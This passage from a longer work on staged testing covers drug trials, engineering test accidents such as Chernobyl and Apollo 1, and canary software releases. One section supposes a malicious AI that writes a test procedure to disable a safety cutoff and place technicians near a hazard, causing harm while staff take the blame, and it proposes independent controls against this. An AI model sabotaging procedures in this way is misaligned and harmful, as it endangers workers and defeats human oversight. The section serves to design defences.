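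The animal results are harder to judge. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a later review, notes that some animals died when researchers looked for the highest tolerable dose and others became weak and unsteady at lower doses. The French committee knew the animal data and still found that the data had justified starting human trials. Animals die in many such studies, so a death at a very high dose is not much of a warning by itself.

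A sentinel could have helped in Rennes if he had kept taking the drug ahead of the others. With a two-day head start, he would have fallen ill when the others had taken three doses, or 150 milligrams. Earlier volunteers had tolerated more than that in total, though not as quickly, so the other five might have escaped serious harm. But the staff would have had to stop dosing as soon as the sentinel fell ill, and in the actual trial they continued after the first man went into hospital.

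### The European rules and the dispute over repeated doses

After the London trial, a British expert group chaired by Gordon Duff recommended giving the first dose of a novel, higher-risk drug to only one person and waiting for any reaction, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The 2007 European guideline adopted this approach by recommending an observation period between the first volunteers. For drugs that looked risky, it also recommended a cautious starting dose based on the smallest expected effect.

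The 2017 revision, which took effect in February 2018, extended sentinel dosing to every cohort, including those that take repeated doses, unless the developer can justify leaving it out. Developers must also set a maximum exposure and stopping rules in advance. In a trial with healthy volunteers, dosing must stop after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after two severe but less serious ones in the same cohort. If a safety problem emerges, investigators and participants must hear of it before anyone takes the next planned dose, a requirement that addresses what went wrong in Rennes on the morning of 11 January.

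Researchers disagree about whether repeated-dose cohorts need sentinels. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* (Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) reports on a 2018 meeting of about 100 drug developers, regulators and others. Of 63 who answered, 57% had used a sentinel in a repeated-dose trial. When asked whether a sentinel was necessary if people had already taken the same doses singly, 19% of respondents said yes, 16% said no, and the rest said it depends. Delegates generally felt a sentinel was needed only if the repeated doses went higher than the single doses had.

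The Rennes trial is a strong counterexample to that rule. Volunteers there had taken single doses twice as large as the daily dose that later killed a man, so no sentinel would have been required under the rule. Supporters of the rule can fairly reply that using a sentinel in every cohort slows a trial, and that for most drugs repeated dosing has no unexpected effects. A sensible compromise would be to require a sentinel whenever the drug or its effects build up in the body, or when nobody knows whether they do.

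Regulators at the meeting wanted sentinels to start at least 24 to 48 hours ahead of the others. The German regulator regularly objected when a plan had no sentinel, while the British one allowed this if given a suitable justification. Such differences matter because companies can choose where to apply. In another poll at the meeting, 89% of respondents said that applicants shop around for the country with the lowest hurdles, mainly to save time.

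### Fialuridine and the latency of harm

For a drug that people take every day, the latency of harm is the time from the first dose to the first visible damage, and they may keep taking the drug for most of that time. This latency was about an hour for TGN1412, four days for BIA 10-2474, and about two to three months for fialuridine, a treatment for hepatitis B.

In 1993, 15 patients were taking fialuridine in a phase 2 trial in the United States. *Evidence-based selection of training compounds for use in the mechanism-based integrated prediction* reports that seven of them developed liver failure after 9 to 13 weeks of treatment. Five died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants. The researchers stopped the trial when the first patient fell ill, but others developed liver failure after they had stopped taking the drug. Fialuridine had become part of the DNA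 in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and the damage continued after the doses stopped.

*2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* reports that 67 patients in earlier trials had taken fialuridine for two to four weeks without signs of liver damage. Within six months of treatment, however, three of them died of liver disease and one of pancreatitis. Reviewers later suspected that the drug was responsible. The patients already had a liver disease, so their deaths would not have seemed unusual at the time.

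A sentinel with a 48-hour head start would not have helped in this trial. Even if the 15 patients had started one at a time, two days apart, all of them would have been on the drug within a month, long before anyone fell ill. To protect the others, the researchers would have had to watch the sentinel for about 13 weeks. Even then, a single sentinel would have had about a 50% chance of staying well, since about half the patients developed liver failure. The researchers would have needed five sentinels for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

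Earlier animal tests had not revealed the danger either. Attarwala notes that mice, rats, dogs and monkeys had tolerated doses a hundred times higher without liver damage. Researchers later gave the drug to woodchucks infected with a related hepatitis virus. The treatment appeared to work for eight weeks, and the animals did not lose weight or show mitochondrial injury until the twelfth. A long enough study in the right species could therefore have revealed the harm before any patient took the drug. Such a study is a much less burdensome way to look for delayed harm than making patients wait at every stage of a trial.

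Some harms take longer to appear than any reasonable pause between patients. Emens and colleagues describe a woman with cervical cancer who received her last dose of a vaccine made from live, modified *Listeria* bacteria in early 2013. In July 2015, doctors found the vaccine's bacteria in her blood. They had apparently survived on an implanted medical device. She died the next month, and the investigators attributed her death to the cancer. Instead of waiting two years between patients, the developers excluded most patients with such implants and gave all participants antibiotics for six months after the last dose.

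### How often first trials go badly wrong

Disasters like those in London and Rennes are rare. Brennan reports that they were the only two severe incidents in about 3,100 first-in-human trials in the EU from 2005 to late 2016. That is roughly one per 1,550 trials. Of the roughly 305,000 participants in all phase 1 trials, 12 fell seriously ill in the two incidents.

Less dramatic events are more common. The Royal Statistical Society cites unpublished figures of 128 serious adverse events in about 65,000 participations at European trial units from 1991 to 1998, or about one in 500. Such counts normally include events that the drug didn't cause.

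These rates come mostly from drugs similar to ones people have already taken, so a drug that works in an entirely new way may carry a higher risk. TGN1412 was the first of its kind. But a drug of a familiar type can also be dangerous. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* notes that before BIA 10-2474, people had tolerated several other FAAH drugs well.

### AI-designed drugs

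AI-designed drugs go through the same phases. Before phase 3, Insilico Medicine's lung drug, rentosertib, went through a 12-week phase 2a trial, a small early form of phase 2. Researchers randomly assigned its 71 patients to four groups. Three groups, 54 patients in all, took different doses of the drug, and the other 17 patients took a placebo.

A trial of this size can reveal common side effects and roughly indicate the right dose, but it can easily miss rare harms. If none of the 54 had suffered a particular serious reaction, the rule of three would still allow a rate of about one in 18. Even if all 320 patients planned for phase 3 took the drug and none had the reaction, the trial could not exclude a rate just under 1%.

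The length of the trial matters at least as much as its size. Fialuridine harmed nearly half the patients in its last trial, so a trial of 54 patients would have been large enough to reveal the harm. But some of the fialuridine patients did not fall ill until the thirteenth week, and a 12-week trial with no follow-up would have missed those cases. The 52 weeks of phase 3 would be long enough to detect harm that took as long to appear as fialuridine's. There is no sign that rentosertib has such an effect. The same limits would apply if chemists had designed the drug without AI.

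AI may change what the earlier laboratory tests have to cover. A chemist who modifies a known drug can check for the harms that similar drugs cause, but for a molecule unlike any existing drug, there are no similar drugs to suggest what to look for or how long to wait. It would be sensible to test such a molecule against many human enzymes, not just its target, because the main suspected cause of the harm from BIA 10-2474 is its effect on enzymes it was not meant to block.

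### The ethics of going first

The first patient in a trial sometimes dies, as happened in 2025 in a gene-therapy trial run by the American company Capsida. Emens and colleagues describe an earlier case in which engineered immune cells meant to attack cancer killed the first two patients who received them, because the cells also recognized a protein in heart muscle. Doctors can stop giving a pill, but they usually can't remove a gene or a living cell from a patient's body.

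Critics can object that sentinel dosing uses a person as a warning device. A healthy volunteer gets no medical benefit from the drug and is treated first to protect the others. The Royal Statistical Society considers the duty not to inflict harm the most contentious ethical issue in trials on healthy people.

One reply is that somebody has to be first, and making the others wait doesn't add to that person's risk. The first man in London would have been just as ill if the other five had not been dosed, and he might have received better care because the doctors would have had one emergency instead of six. This answers the objection that the sentinel is worse off than under simultaneous dosing, but it doesn't show that anyone should take the drug at all. As the Royal Statistical Society notes, the protection a sentinel gives others is no reason for a volunteer to accept the risk.

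Defenders of such trials also appeal to consent. The Society wants all volunteers to be insured, to see the whole plan except who will get the placebo, and to receive the estimated risks as numbers. Some ethicists suggest comparing the risk with those that people freely accept in sports such as rock climbing. But consent can mean little even when the company is honest. The Society observes that a company could tell volunteers everything it knows about a drug but know very little because it has made little effort to find out.

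This applies quite strongly to an AI's design that nobody fully understands. The company would have to tell volunteers that it can't reliably quantify the risk, and they could still agree to take part. But it would first have to run every informative test on cells and animals, because volunteers should not be exposed to a harm that a test on liver cells could have revealed.

Limiting each person's risk is also not enough to make a trial acceptable. Suppose a regulator allows each volunteer at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and a drug carries a 1 in 5,000 chance. The company could meet the limit by recruiting a second volunteer and tossing a coin to decide which of them gets the drug, but the expected harm would be unchanged. The Royal Statistical Society therefore recommends judging a trial by the number of serious reactions it is likely to cause, and leaving each volunteer to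 weigh their own risk.

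## Tests that create dangers of their own

The six men who fell ill in London would have stayed well without the drug trial. The danger in such a trial comes mainly from the drug. Engineers testing a machine often add a second danger, because they have to change the machine to test it. They may switch off a protection that would interrupt the test, choose unusual settings, attach temporary equipment or bring extra people close. This altered state is called a test configuration.

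A test configuration is a separate way of operating a machine, and people often understand it less well than normal use. Operators gain years of experience with normal operation, and designers analyse both it and the accidents they foresee. A test configuration may exist only once, for a few hours, and the people who plan it may be experts in only the part they want to test.

The fifth premise of staged testing is that a test doesn't add more danger than it removes. Suppose a plant has a 1% chance of ever needing its backup system, and an untested backup has a 20% chance of failing and causing a disaster, so leaving it untested carries a 0.2% risk. A test that would reveal any fault, but has a 0.05% chance of causing the same disaster, is well worth running once. If engineers need four attempts to get a clear answer, the tests add about 0.2% of risk, which cancels the benefit.

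### The run-down test at Chernobyl

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine tested a safety feature of reactor 4. If the plant lost its electricity supply, its cooling pumps would lose power. But a turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam stops, and the designers wanted it to drive the pumps as it slowed down. The plant had started operating the reactor in December 1983 without testing this feature. Engineers had tried the idea on reactor 3 in 1982, but the turbine's output faded too soon. They ran further tests in 1984 and 1985.

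The most authoritative account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers. It includes the findings of a Soviet commission, which objected to treating the test as purely electrical because it changed the power supply to the reactor's pumps and interfered with the reactor's protection systems. The commission thought the planners didn't know how the reactor would behave under the planned conditions.

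The Chernobyl test was meant to run at 700 megawatts of heat, about a fifth of full power. On the afternoon of 25 April 1986, the regional grid controller asked the plant to keep supplying electricity, so the reactor ran at half power for hours longer than planned. Shortly after midnight, while operators were changing control systems, the power fell to about 30 megawatts, for reasons that investigators never settled. The operators could raise it only to about 200 megawatts, but they went ahead with the test.

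At low power, xenon, a by-product of the nuclear reaction, was building up in the core and absorbing the neutrons that sustain the reaction. To compensate, the operators withdrew control rods, which also absorb neutrons. They were supposed to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but a later calculation found only 8. They probably didn't know this, because the computer that worked out the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation.

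This state was dangerous for two reasons. In this type of reactor, cooling water absorbed some neutrons, so when it boiled into steam, the reaction could speed up and boil more water. At 200 megawatts, the water entering the core was only about 3°C below boiling, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam.

The shutdown rods also had a fault. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When a fully withdrawn rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and sped up the reaction there before the absorbing part arrived, and full insertion took 18 seconds.

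The test began at 1:23:04 a.m. The power stayed steady for about half a minute. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the shutdown button, and investigators don't know why. Within three seconds alarms showed the power rising fast, and six seconds after that an alarm indicated that a fuel channel had burst. The IAEA's advisers consider the descending control rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". The Soviet commission thought that since about 12:30, almost an hour before the test, the operators might have been unable to shut the reactor down without damaging the core.

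### Disabled protections and the question of blame

The safety systems that staff disabled at Chernobyl might not have prevented the accident, though people often blame it on their absence. Staff switched off the emergency cooling with the chief engineer's authorization, and it stayed off for about 11 hours because of the delay. The advisers concluded that this made no difference. As normal procedures required at low power, staff also blocked an automatic shutdown that would have acted when the turbine stopped. That shutdown would have sent down the same faulty rods about half a minute earlier, and might well have destroyed the reactor then.

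In August 1986, Soviet experts told the IAEA that the accident resulted from an extremely improbable series of violations by the operators. The agency's advisers found this plausible. By 1992 they had learned that some of the supposed violations, such as running the reactor below 700 megawatts and using all eight main pumps, had broken no rule. They had also learned that engineers had discovered the rod fault in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer had told other plants about it and promised changes, but had not made them.

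The advisers therefore put more of the blame on the design and on the Soviet system of regulation. They still called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged", especially the decision to change the test on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power. Both judgments seem fair, because the operators could not have known that the shutdown rods could speed up the reaction, but they knew that the reactor was not in the state the plan required.

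Parts of the revised account remain disputed. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the high coolant flow had not made the reactor unstable. He had an obvious interest in defending the staff, but the Soviet commission also thought the extra pumps had, if anything, slowed the runaway.

### Apollo 1

On 27 January 1967, a cabin fire killed three astronauts in an Apollo spacecraft on top of a rocket in Florida during a launch rehearsal. The rehearsal was meant to check whether the spacecraft and rocket could run on their own power after crews disconnected the cables (Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson, 1979, *Chariots for Apollo*).

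NASA had not classified the test as hazardous. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history, explains that the rocket and spacecraft held no fuel and that the rocket's explosive devices were not installed. *Moonport*, another NASA history, adds that the spacecraft had already run for longer in a test chamber. But the danger was inside the cabin, where the astronauts were breathing pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure. The cabin therefore held more than five times as much oxygen as it would have with ordinary air. It also contained about 70 pounds of flammable netting, foam and Velcro.

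Because of the classification, no fire or medical crews were standing by. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to open, and the Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* concludes that the pressure kept the inner hatch from opening until the cabin ruptured. According to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968), NASA's only explanation was that it believed it had eliminated every source of ignition. The committee blamed complacency after many successful tests and launches with pure oxygen.

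### The Gulfstream G650

On 2 April 2011, the American manufacturer Gulfstream was testing how its new business jet, the G650, took off on one engine. On the twelfth takeoff of the day, the right wing stalled, suddenly losing much of its lift. The aircraft rolled, hit the ground and burned, killing all four people on board.

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and near the ground it stalls at a shallower angle. *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, found that Gulfstream had allowed for this effect but underestimated it. The company had used the same estimate to set the stall warning, so the pilots received no warning.

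Earlier tests had given two signs of a problem. The same wing had stalled during two takeoffs, though without touching the runway, and Gulfstream had not worked out why. The aircraft had also kept exceeding its target speed just after takeoff. A mistaken assumption had made the target too low, but the company tried to reach it by changing how the pilots raised the nose. The NTSB attributes these errors partly to schedule pressure and thinks a simulation could have shown that the target was unreachable.

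### A Starship on the test stand

On 18 June 2025, SpaceX was loading fuel and liquid oxygen into the upper stage of a Starship rocket at a Texas site for a test that would fire its six engines while it was held down. The rocket exploded before the firing began. According to the Associated Press (2025), SpaceX had kept the area around the site clear, and nobody was hurt.

Dinner's *SpaceX completes investigation into recent Starship failures, clears the way for Flight 10* (2025) reports that SpaceX traced the explosion to a damaged nitrogen tank. Its inspections had missed the damage or could not have detected it. SpacePolicyOnline's *On-Pad Explosion Deals Another Setback to Starship* (2025) reports that Elon Musk, who runs the company, said early data suggested the tank had failed below its proof pressure, the pressure it should have withstood. The engineers were about to test the engines,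 but the fault was in a part they were not testing.

The explosion also damaged the only site where SpaceX could do such firings for Starship, according to Astronomy's *SpaceX Starship explodes on test stand ahead of 10th flight*. It probably also damaged a test tank for next-generation boosters, according to NASASpaceflight (2025). SpaceX has since lowered the pressure in its nitrogen tanks, covered them during assembly and added inspections. That November, a new Starship booster burst during a ground pressure test, again without injuries, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s New Starship Booster Bursts Apart in Ground Test* (2025).

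### Where the danger came from

These accidents had four main sources of danger, in different combinations.

| Test | Removed protection | Operation at the edge | Novelty of the state | People drawn close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Emergency cooling and one automatic shutdown, with little effect on the outcome | Water close to boiling, nearly all rods withdrawn | Low power with heavy xenon build-up, which designers had not analysed | Of little importance, since the harm spread far beyond the site |
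| Apollo 1 | No rescue crews | Pure oxygen above normal air pressure | Little, since NASA had used such oxygen for years | Three astronauts behind a slow hatch |
| G650 | None removed, but the stall warning was set wrongly | Takeoff close to a stall, on one engine | A new wing close to the ground | Four crew on board |
| Starship | None known | Full fuelling of a rocket with a damaged tank | Little, since such firings are routine | Nobody |

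A removed protection is the easiest of these to notice, because someone has to throw a switch or sign a form to remove it, but it was not the main cause of any of the four accidents. Novelty is harder to judge. NASA's long experience with pure oxygen made the Apollo test seem safer than it was, but NASA had not learned from that experience what would happen if a fire started.

Keeping people away is the only one of the four remedies that works without anyone understanding the fault. SpaceX didn't know about the damaged tank, but its staff were far enough away. Testers can't always do this, since a test of a pilot's takeoff technique needs a pilot. Keeping people away also fails if the harm travels further than planners expect, as it did at Castle Bravo.

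### The reply that tests are meant to find danger

Engineers can object that tests are meant to find danger, so an explosion on a test stand is a success. This is a good argument in Starship's case, because the damaged tank might otherwise have failed during a launch, and Starship debris had already fallen around inhabited islands that year. SpaceX lost a rocket and much of a test site, but it found a fault and changed its tanks.

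The reply is weaker for Chernobyl, though not baseless. The rod fault was real, and the Soviet commission described how a similar accident could have happened without any test. If the reactor had automatically cut its power from full to a low level, within about an hour too few rods might have remained in the core, and shutting it down could then have destroyed it. The 1986 test exposed a danger that already existed. But engineers had found the same fault at Ignalina three years earlier without losing a reactor, so the designers could already have acted on most of what they learned about the rods from the accident.

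The Apollo fire also revealed a danger that would have been present at launch. Investigators later burned a full-size model of the cabin with nobody inside, and the fire closely matched the real one. If NASA had done this first, it would have learned of the danger without any deaths. Gulfstream could also have learned from a simulation, or from the two stalls that hurt nobody.

The reply works when the test reveals a fault that matters in real use, the harm stays within limits that people accepted beforehand, and no safer test would have revealed the same fault. It doesn't excuse a danger that only the test setup creates. For example, if engineers bypass a working safety valve and the vessel bursts, they learn little beyond the fact that the vessel needs the valve.

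### Reviewing the test itself

A company that has reviewed a design for safety still has to review the test separately. The reviewers should start by listing every difference between the test and normal operation, including who is present. At least one reviewer needs to understand the whole system, since a turbine specialist may not know how a pump affects a reactor.

Reviewers need to analyse a test's differences from normal operation together, as well as one by one. At Chernobyl, low power, eight pumps and a blocked automatic shutdown were each permitted, but nobody had analysed them in combination. If a test requires ten changes and staff can make them in any order, the plant could pass through any of 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 altered states. If operators keep to a fixed order, it passes through only ten, and reviewers can examine each of these in advance.

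For each protection that staff will switch off, the reviewers should ask what it guards against, what will replace it and when it must come back on. If the test is delayed, the protection should come back on automatically, or someone should at least have to decide again whether to leave it off. The remaining alarms should not depend on the estimate under test. If Gulfstream had set its stall warning for a much shallower angle, the warning might have interrupted some good takeoffs, but it would also have given the pilots a chance to react before the wing stalled.

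The reviewers also need to know how staff can stop the test, and whether that method works in every state the test will pass through. At Chernobyl, shutting down the reactor, the usual way to make it safe, probably destroyed it. The plan should set limits beyond which the test ends, and the test should also end if staff can't reach the planned starting conditions. Staff should not begin another run until they have explained any unexpected results from earlier ones, even if nobody was hurt.

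Finally, the reviewers should assume that the test will go wrong and ask who would be nearby. They can replace people with instruments, or run the test first without anyone inside. If people have to be there, rescuers should be ready. The NTSB called the G650 crash survivable, according to the aviation magazine AIN (2012). In its recommendations, the NTSB asked for advance coordination of high-risk flights with airport rescue crews, and for outside experts to audit Gulfstream's safety management before its next major test programme.

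### When an AI writes the test procedure

A test procedure is also a design, because it specifies what people should do. Suppose the oracle that proposed the solvent process also writes the procedure for its first full-size test. The procedure requires staff to bypass the high-temperature cutoff, because the test will briefly exceed the normal limit, and requires ten technicians to stand beside the reactor and take samples. Each instruction has a plausible reason, but together they remove a protection and put ten people next to the hazard.

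If the oracle is malicious, it can do its harm during the test, so it doesn't need a hidden fault that survives testing. The solvent process itself could be sound. Reviewers who study only the process would then find nothing wrong, and after an accident they might blame the staff for switching off the cutoff.

An honest AI can make the same mistake if it works from drawings and manuals, because it may not know that a valve sticks or that workers have moved a sensor. The Chernobyl planners also had manuals, but these didn't explain that the number of rods in the core affected whether the shutdown system would work.

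Before they see the AI's procedure, the company's own staff should therefore write down which protections must stay on, how close people may come and which readings end the test, so that a persuasive explanation doesn't influence their choices. As with the forecast for an exclusion zone, the AI may then add precautions but not remove any. If it argues that a protection has to come off, a separate team should look for another way to run the test. The company should cancel the test if the team can neither find one nor show that a replacement protection is adequate.

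Late changes to a test procedure need particular care, because an AI can rewrite a long procedure in minutes. NASA issued a 209-page revision of the Apollo 1 test procedure at 5:30 the evening before the test, and four more pages on the morning of the test. The Apollo 204 Review Board found that these revisions didn't contribute to the fire during the test, but left staff too little time to become familiar with the procedure. A company using an AI could produce a revision that long while the test is running. It should settle on one version before the test starts, and treat any later change as a new test that needs a new review.

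If the AI also runs the test, separate equipment that it can't alter should enforce the limits. Written rules are not enough, because an AI that adjusts the temperature or flow to keep a test going may steer the plant into a state that nobody has reviewed, much as the operators did at 200 megawatts. Before the test, engineers should check, using harmless materials where they can, that the separate equipment can bring the plant to a safe state from every condition the test allows.

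## Partial release of software

A software company can usually test a new version in normal use by giving it to a few users and watching what happens. If something goes wrong, the company can often restore the old version within minutes. Even so, several of the largest recent outages hit companies that already released most of their code this way.

### Canary releases

A canary release sends a software change to a small share of machines before the rest. The name refers to the canaries that coal miners carried to warn them of poisonous gas. Companies often divide their machines into groups called rings and send the change to one ring after another. After each ring, they monitor crashes, error messages and response times for a set period called the bake-in time.

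Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, releases new versions of its programs this way several times a day. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) explains that each team must decide in advance which measurements would count as a failure and how to respond. New versions go first to employees, then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on the free service. If a measurement crosses its limit, the system restores the old version without anyone's approval. Staged testing usually depends on managers being willing to stop after a bad result, but automatic reversal largely removes that dependence.

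Restoring the old version of a program doesn't always undo the harm. If the new version has deleted customers' files, the old one won't bring them back. Releasing to free customers first also protects paying customers by putting the free customers at more risk. Free customers save money in return, but van de Poel's conditions would still require the company to tell them they are getting the new version first and let them withdraw.

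### A budget for harm

Many companies choose the size of each stage by rule of thumb, and Apple's App Store offers a fixed seven-day schedule. A fixed schedule delays good updates and may spread bad ones too fast. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes an algorithm that calculates the size of each stage from the results so far.

The company starts by choosing a budget, which is the most harm it will accept over the whole release, and a small probability *δ* of exceeding it. Harm here means how much worse users fare with the new version than they would have with the old one. Nobody can observe how those users would have fared, so the company estimates it from a control group of randomly chosen users who keep the old version.

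The company then divides *δ* among the stages. If each of *T* stages has a probability *Δ* of exhausting the budget, given that earlier stages have not, the budget lasts through all of them with probability (1 − *Δ*)ᵀ. Setting this equal to 1 − *δ* gives

*Δ* = 1 − (1 − *δ*)^(1/*T*)

For a 5% risk spread over ten stages, *Δ* is about 0.5%.

Before each stage, the algorithm estimates the update's effect and how uncertain that estimate is. It then finds the largest number of users who could receive the update while keeping the probability of exhausting the budget at or below *Δ*. If even one user would exceed that limit, it gives the update to nobody in that stage. It never gives the update to more than half the users, because the goal is an even split between the two versions, which gives the clearest comparison.

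Suppose a large online shop releases an update in ten stages and will accept a 5% chance of losing more than 500 orders in total. It first gives the update to 200 users and keeps 200 others as a control group. Users with the update place 0.1 fewer orders each on average, so the shop has probably lost about 20 orders. If orders per user have a standard deviation of one, the true loss per user could plausibly be three times as large. With no prior information about the update's effect, the algorithm allows 1,200 users in the next stage. In the stage after that, it allows about 1,100 if the combined results still show a loss of 0.1 orders per user, or about 3,750 if they show no loss.

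Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases for each of several kinds of outcome. When the update's effect stayed constant, the algorithm exceeded its budget about 1.2% of the time, well below the 5% allowed. It failed when the effect kept getting worse, because it set the size of each stage from earlier, milder results. The budget therefore limits harm less reliably than a flask's volume does, because the budget depends on a forecast and the volume doesn't.

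The algorithm also assumes that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which version other users have. Suppose an update makes each phone send twice as many requests to a shared database, which can handle 50% more than its normal load. When 1% of phones have the update, the load rises by only 1%, too little to notice. When more than half have it, the database can't keep up and responses slow down for everyone. People with the old version wait just as long as people with the new one, so the difference between the groups stays near zero and the algorithm records no harm.

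### CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs in the core of Windows to look for signs of an attack, and an error there can crash the whole machine. The company releases new versions of the program and also sends out small files that list suspicious patterns, to keep up with new threats.

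CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a version of the program released that February, which could check for a new type of pattern. The definition of this type had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the program then did not need to look up a 21st value. All 12 of the engineers' automated test cases had a wildcard in that field, as did the first few pattern files sent to customers.

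On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a file with a specific value in its 21st field. The file had passed validation because the validation software was also written on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike did not release files of this kind in stages.

A canary release would have caught this fault. The crash came the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity, so a short trial on a few computers would probably have been enough, even if the engineers suspected nothing about the 21st field.

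The earlier clean releases, however, had not tested that field, because no computer running them had looked up a 21st value. Even if a million computers had run the earlier files without crashing, the rule of three could not be used to put the failure rate from this fault below 3 in a million. The number of trials for this fault was zero, so the rule gives no upper bound.

CrowdStrike has since added canary testing for its pattern files and now releases them to successive groups of machines. Customers can choose when to receive them. The company also tests every field with a non-wildcard value. Falcon now checks that a value exists before reading it, which should prevent this kind of crash even if the tests miss another mismatch.

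### Google Cloud and accidental triggers

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 involved a fault that had passed through a staged release. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's own report. On 29 May, Google added a feature to the program that checks each customer's requests against their permitted limits, and released the new code region by region. The code couldn't handle a blank field in the policies that set those limits. No policy with a blank field existed yet, so the faulty part of the code didn't run during the release and every region looked healthy.

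Two weeks later someone entered a policy with blank fields. Google copies its policies around the world within seconds, and the program began crashing in every region at once.

An unplanned blank field triggered the failure. Waiting longer between rollout stages would have helped only if someone had happened to enter a policy with that field blank before the code reached every region. The blank field also spread much faster than the code had. By the time it appeared, Google had already finished the staged rollout, so staging no longer limited the damage.

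Google says it would have caught the fault if it had put the new feature behind a flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on a feature in one region at a time. That is true if the blank policy had arrived while the feature was on in only a few places, but a flag would have made little difference once the feature was on everywhere. Google's plan to spread policy data gradually is a better remedy, because it would limit the damage whenever the blank policy arrived.

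Engineers can also record which parts of a program have run during a canary release, and leave the others switched off until a test has run them. Such a record would have shown that nobody had tried Google's new code. This method is less useful when a fault needs an unusual combination of circumstances, because each part of the program may have run many times without that combination.

### Cloudflare's outages and remedies

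The first of Cloudflare's two large outages in late 2025 came on 18 November, while the company was gradually changing the permissions on a database. Every few minutes, this database produced a file for Cloudflare's bot detector. Where the change had taken effect, the database listed some entries more than once. The file normally described about 60 traits of web traffic, but the duplicates pushed it past a limit of 200, and the programs that read it failed. Cloudflare (2025) reported that most traffic recovered about three hours after the first errors.

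Changing the database gradually made the problem harder to diagnose. The database produced a good or a bad file depending on which of its machines handled the request, and each file went to the whole network at once. Cloudflare's service therefore failed, recovered and failed again, and at first engineers suspected an attack. If Cloudflare had also sent out the file gradually, engineers could have compared machines that had the new file with machines that didn't.

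On 5 December, Cloudflare was gradually releasing protection against a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool didn't work with the change, so engineers switched the tool off. They didn't do this gradually, but used a system that reaches every server within seconds. They had used this emergency switch before, but never on this type of rule, and doing so triggered a coding error that had gone unnoticed for years. The resulting disruption lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

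By spring 2026 Cloudflare had built a system that applies canary releases to most configuration changes as well as to programs. When one of its programs receives a file it can't read, the program now keeps using the last good file if possible. If not, it either lets traffic through without the check or blocks it, depending on which does less harm.

Work on this safety programme itself caused an outage. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe an automated task that was meant to remove internet addresses customers no longer wanted. Because of a badly formed query, it began gradually removing all 4,306 blocks of addresses that customers had brought to Cloudflare. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 blocks had been removed. At that rate, it would have removed the rest in another two and a half hours. The slow pace limited the damage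 only because someone noticed in time. Cloudflare now plans to automatically stop any process that withdraws addresses unusually fast.

### Harms that need many machines

Some failures arise only when many machines do the same thing at the same time. Google's engineers disabled the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. As its servers restarted, they all requested data from the same database and overloaded it.

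A canary release on 1% of servers can miss a failure that occurs only when all the servers restart together. Suppose 10,000 servers each request data from a database when they restart, and repeat the request if they get no answer within ten seconds. If the database can answer 100 requests a second, the 100 servers in the canary release all have their data within a second. When all 10,000 restart together, 9,000 of them give up and repeat their requests, while the database may still be working through the old ones.

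The usual remedy is for each server to wait a random time before trying again, and to wait longer after each failure. Google's program lacked this protection. Cloudflare had a similar problem after its November outage, when a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its control panel.

Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 shows that failures can also spread from one machine to the next. In July, the company had released a fix for the servers that connect users to Microsoft 365. According to Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, the fix contained a bug that made servers lock up under a certain kind of load, but the bug caused no trouble for over three months. Microsoft (2026) attributes the outage to three things happening at once: maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Each was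 ordinary, and even the combination was within normal limits.

When some servers locked up, the system moved their users to the others, which then locked up too. Within two hours more than 80% had stopped responding, and the outage lasted nearly 24 hours. Woodruff notes that staged release and quick reversal did not help against a change that was months old. In this kind of failure, the harm is also not tied to the number of units exposed, because even a few faulty servers can bring down sound ones that lack the spare capacity to take over their work.

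Engineers can test for some of these failures without waiting for a crisis. They can direct extra traffic to a few servers until each carries more than it would at the busiest hour. Like the small sealed cell that revealed the danger in T2's recipe, this small test matches the ratio that matters, here the load per server. It won't reveal a bottleneck in something all the servers share. To find such a bottleneck, engineers can send simulated traffic to a separate copy of the system, or restart a large group of real servers at a quiet time.

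### The case for fast security updates

Companies that send changes everywhere at once often have a good reason. CrowdStrike's pattern files and Cloudflare's bot detector both need frequent updates because attackers change their methods. A machine stays exposed until it gets a security update, so the delay from staging also does harm.

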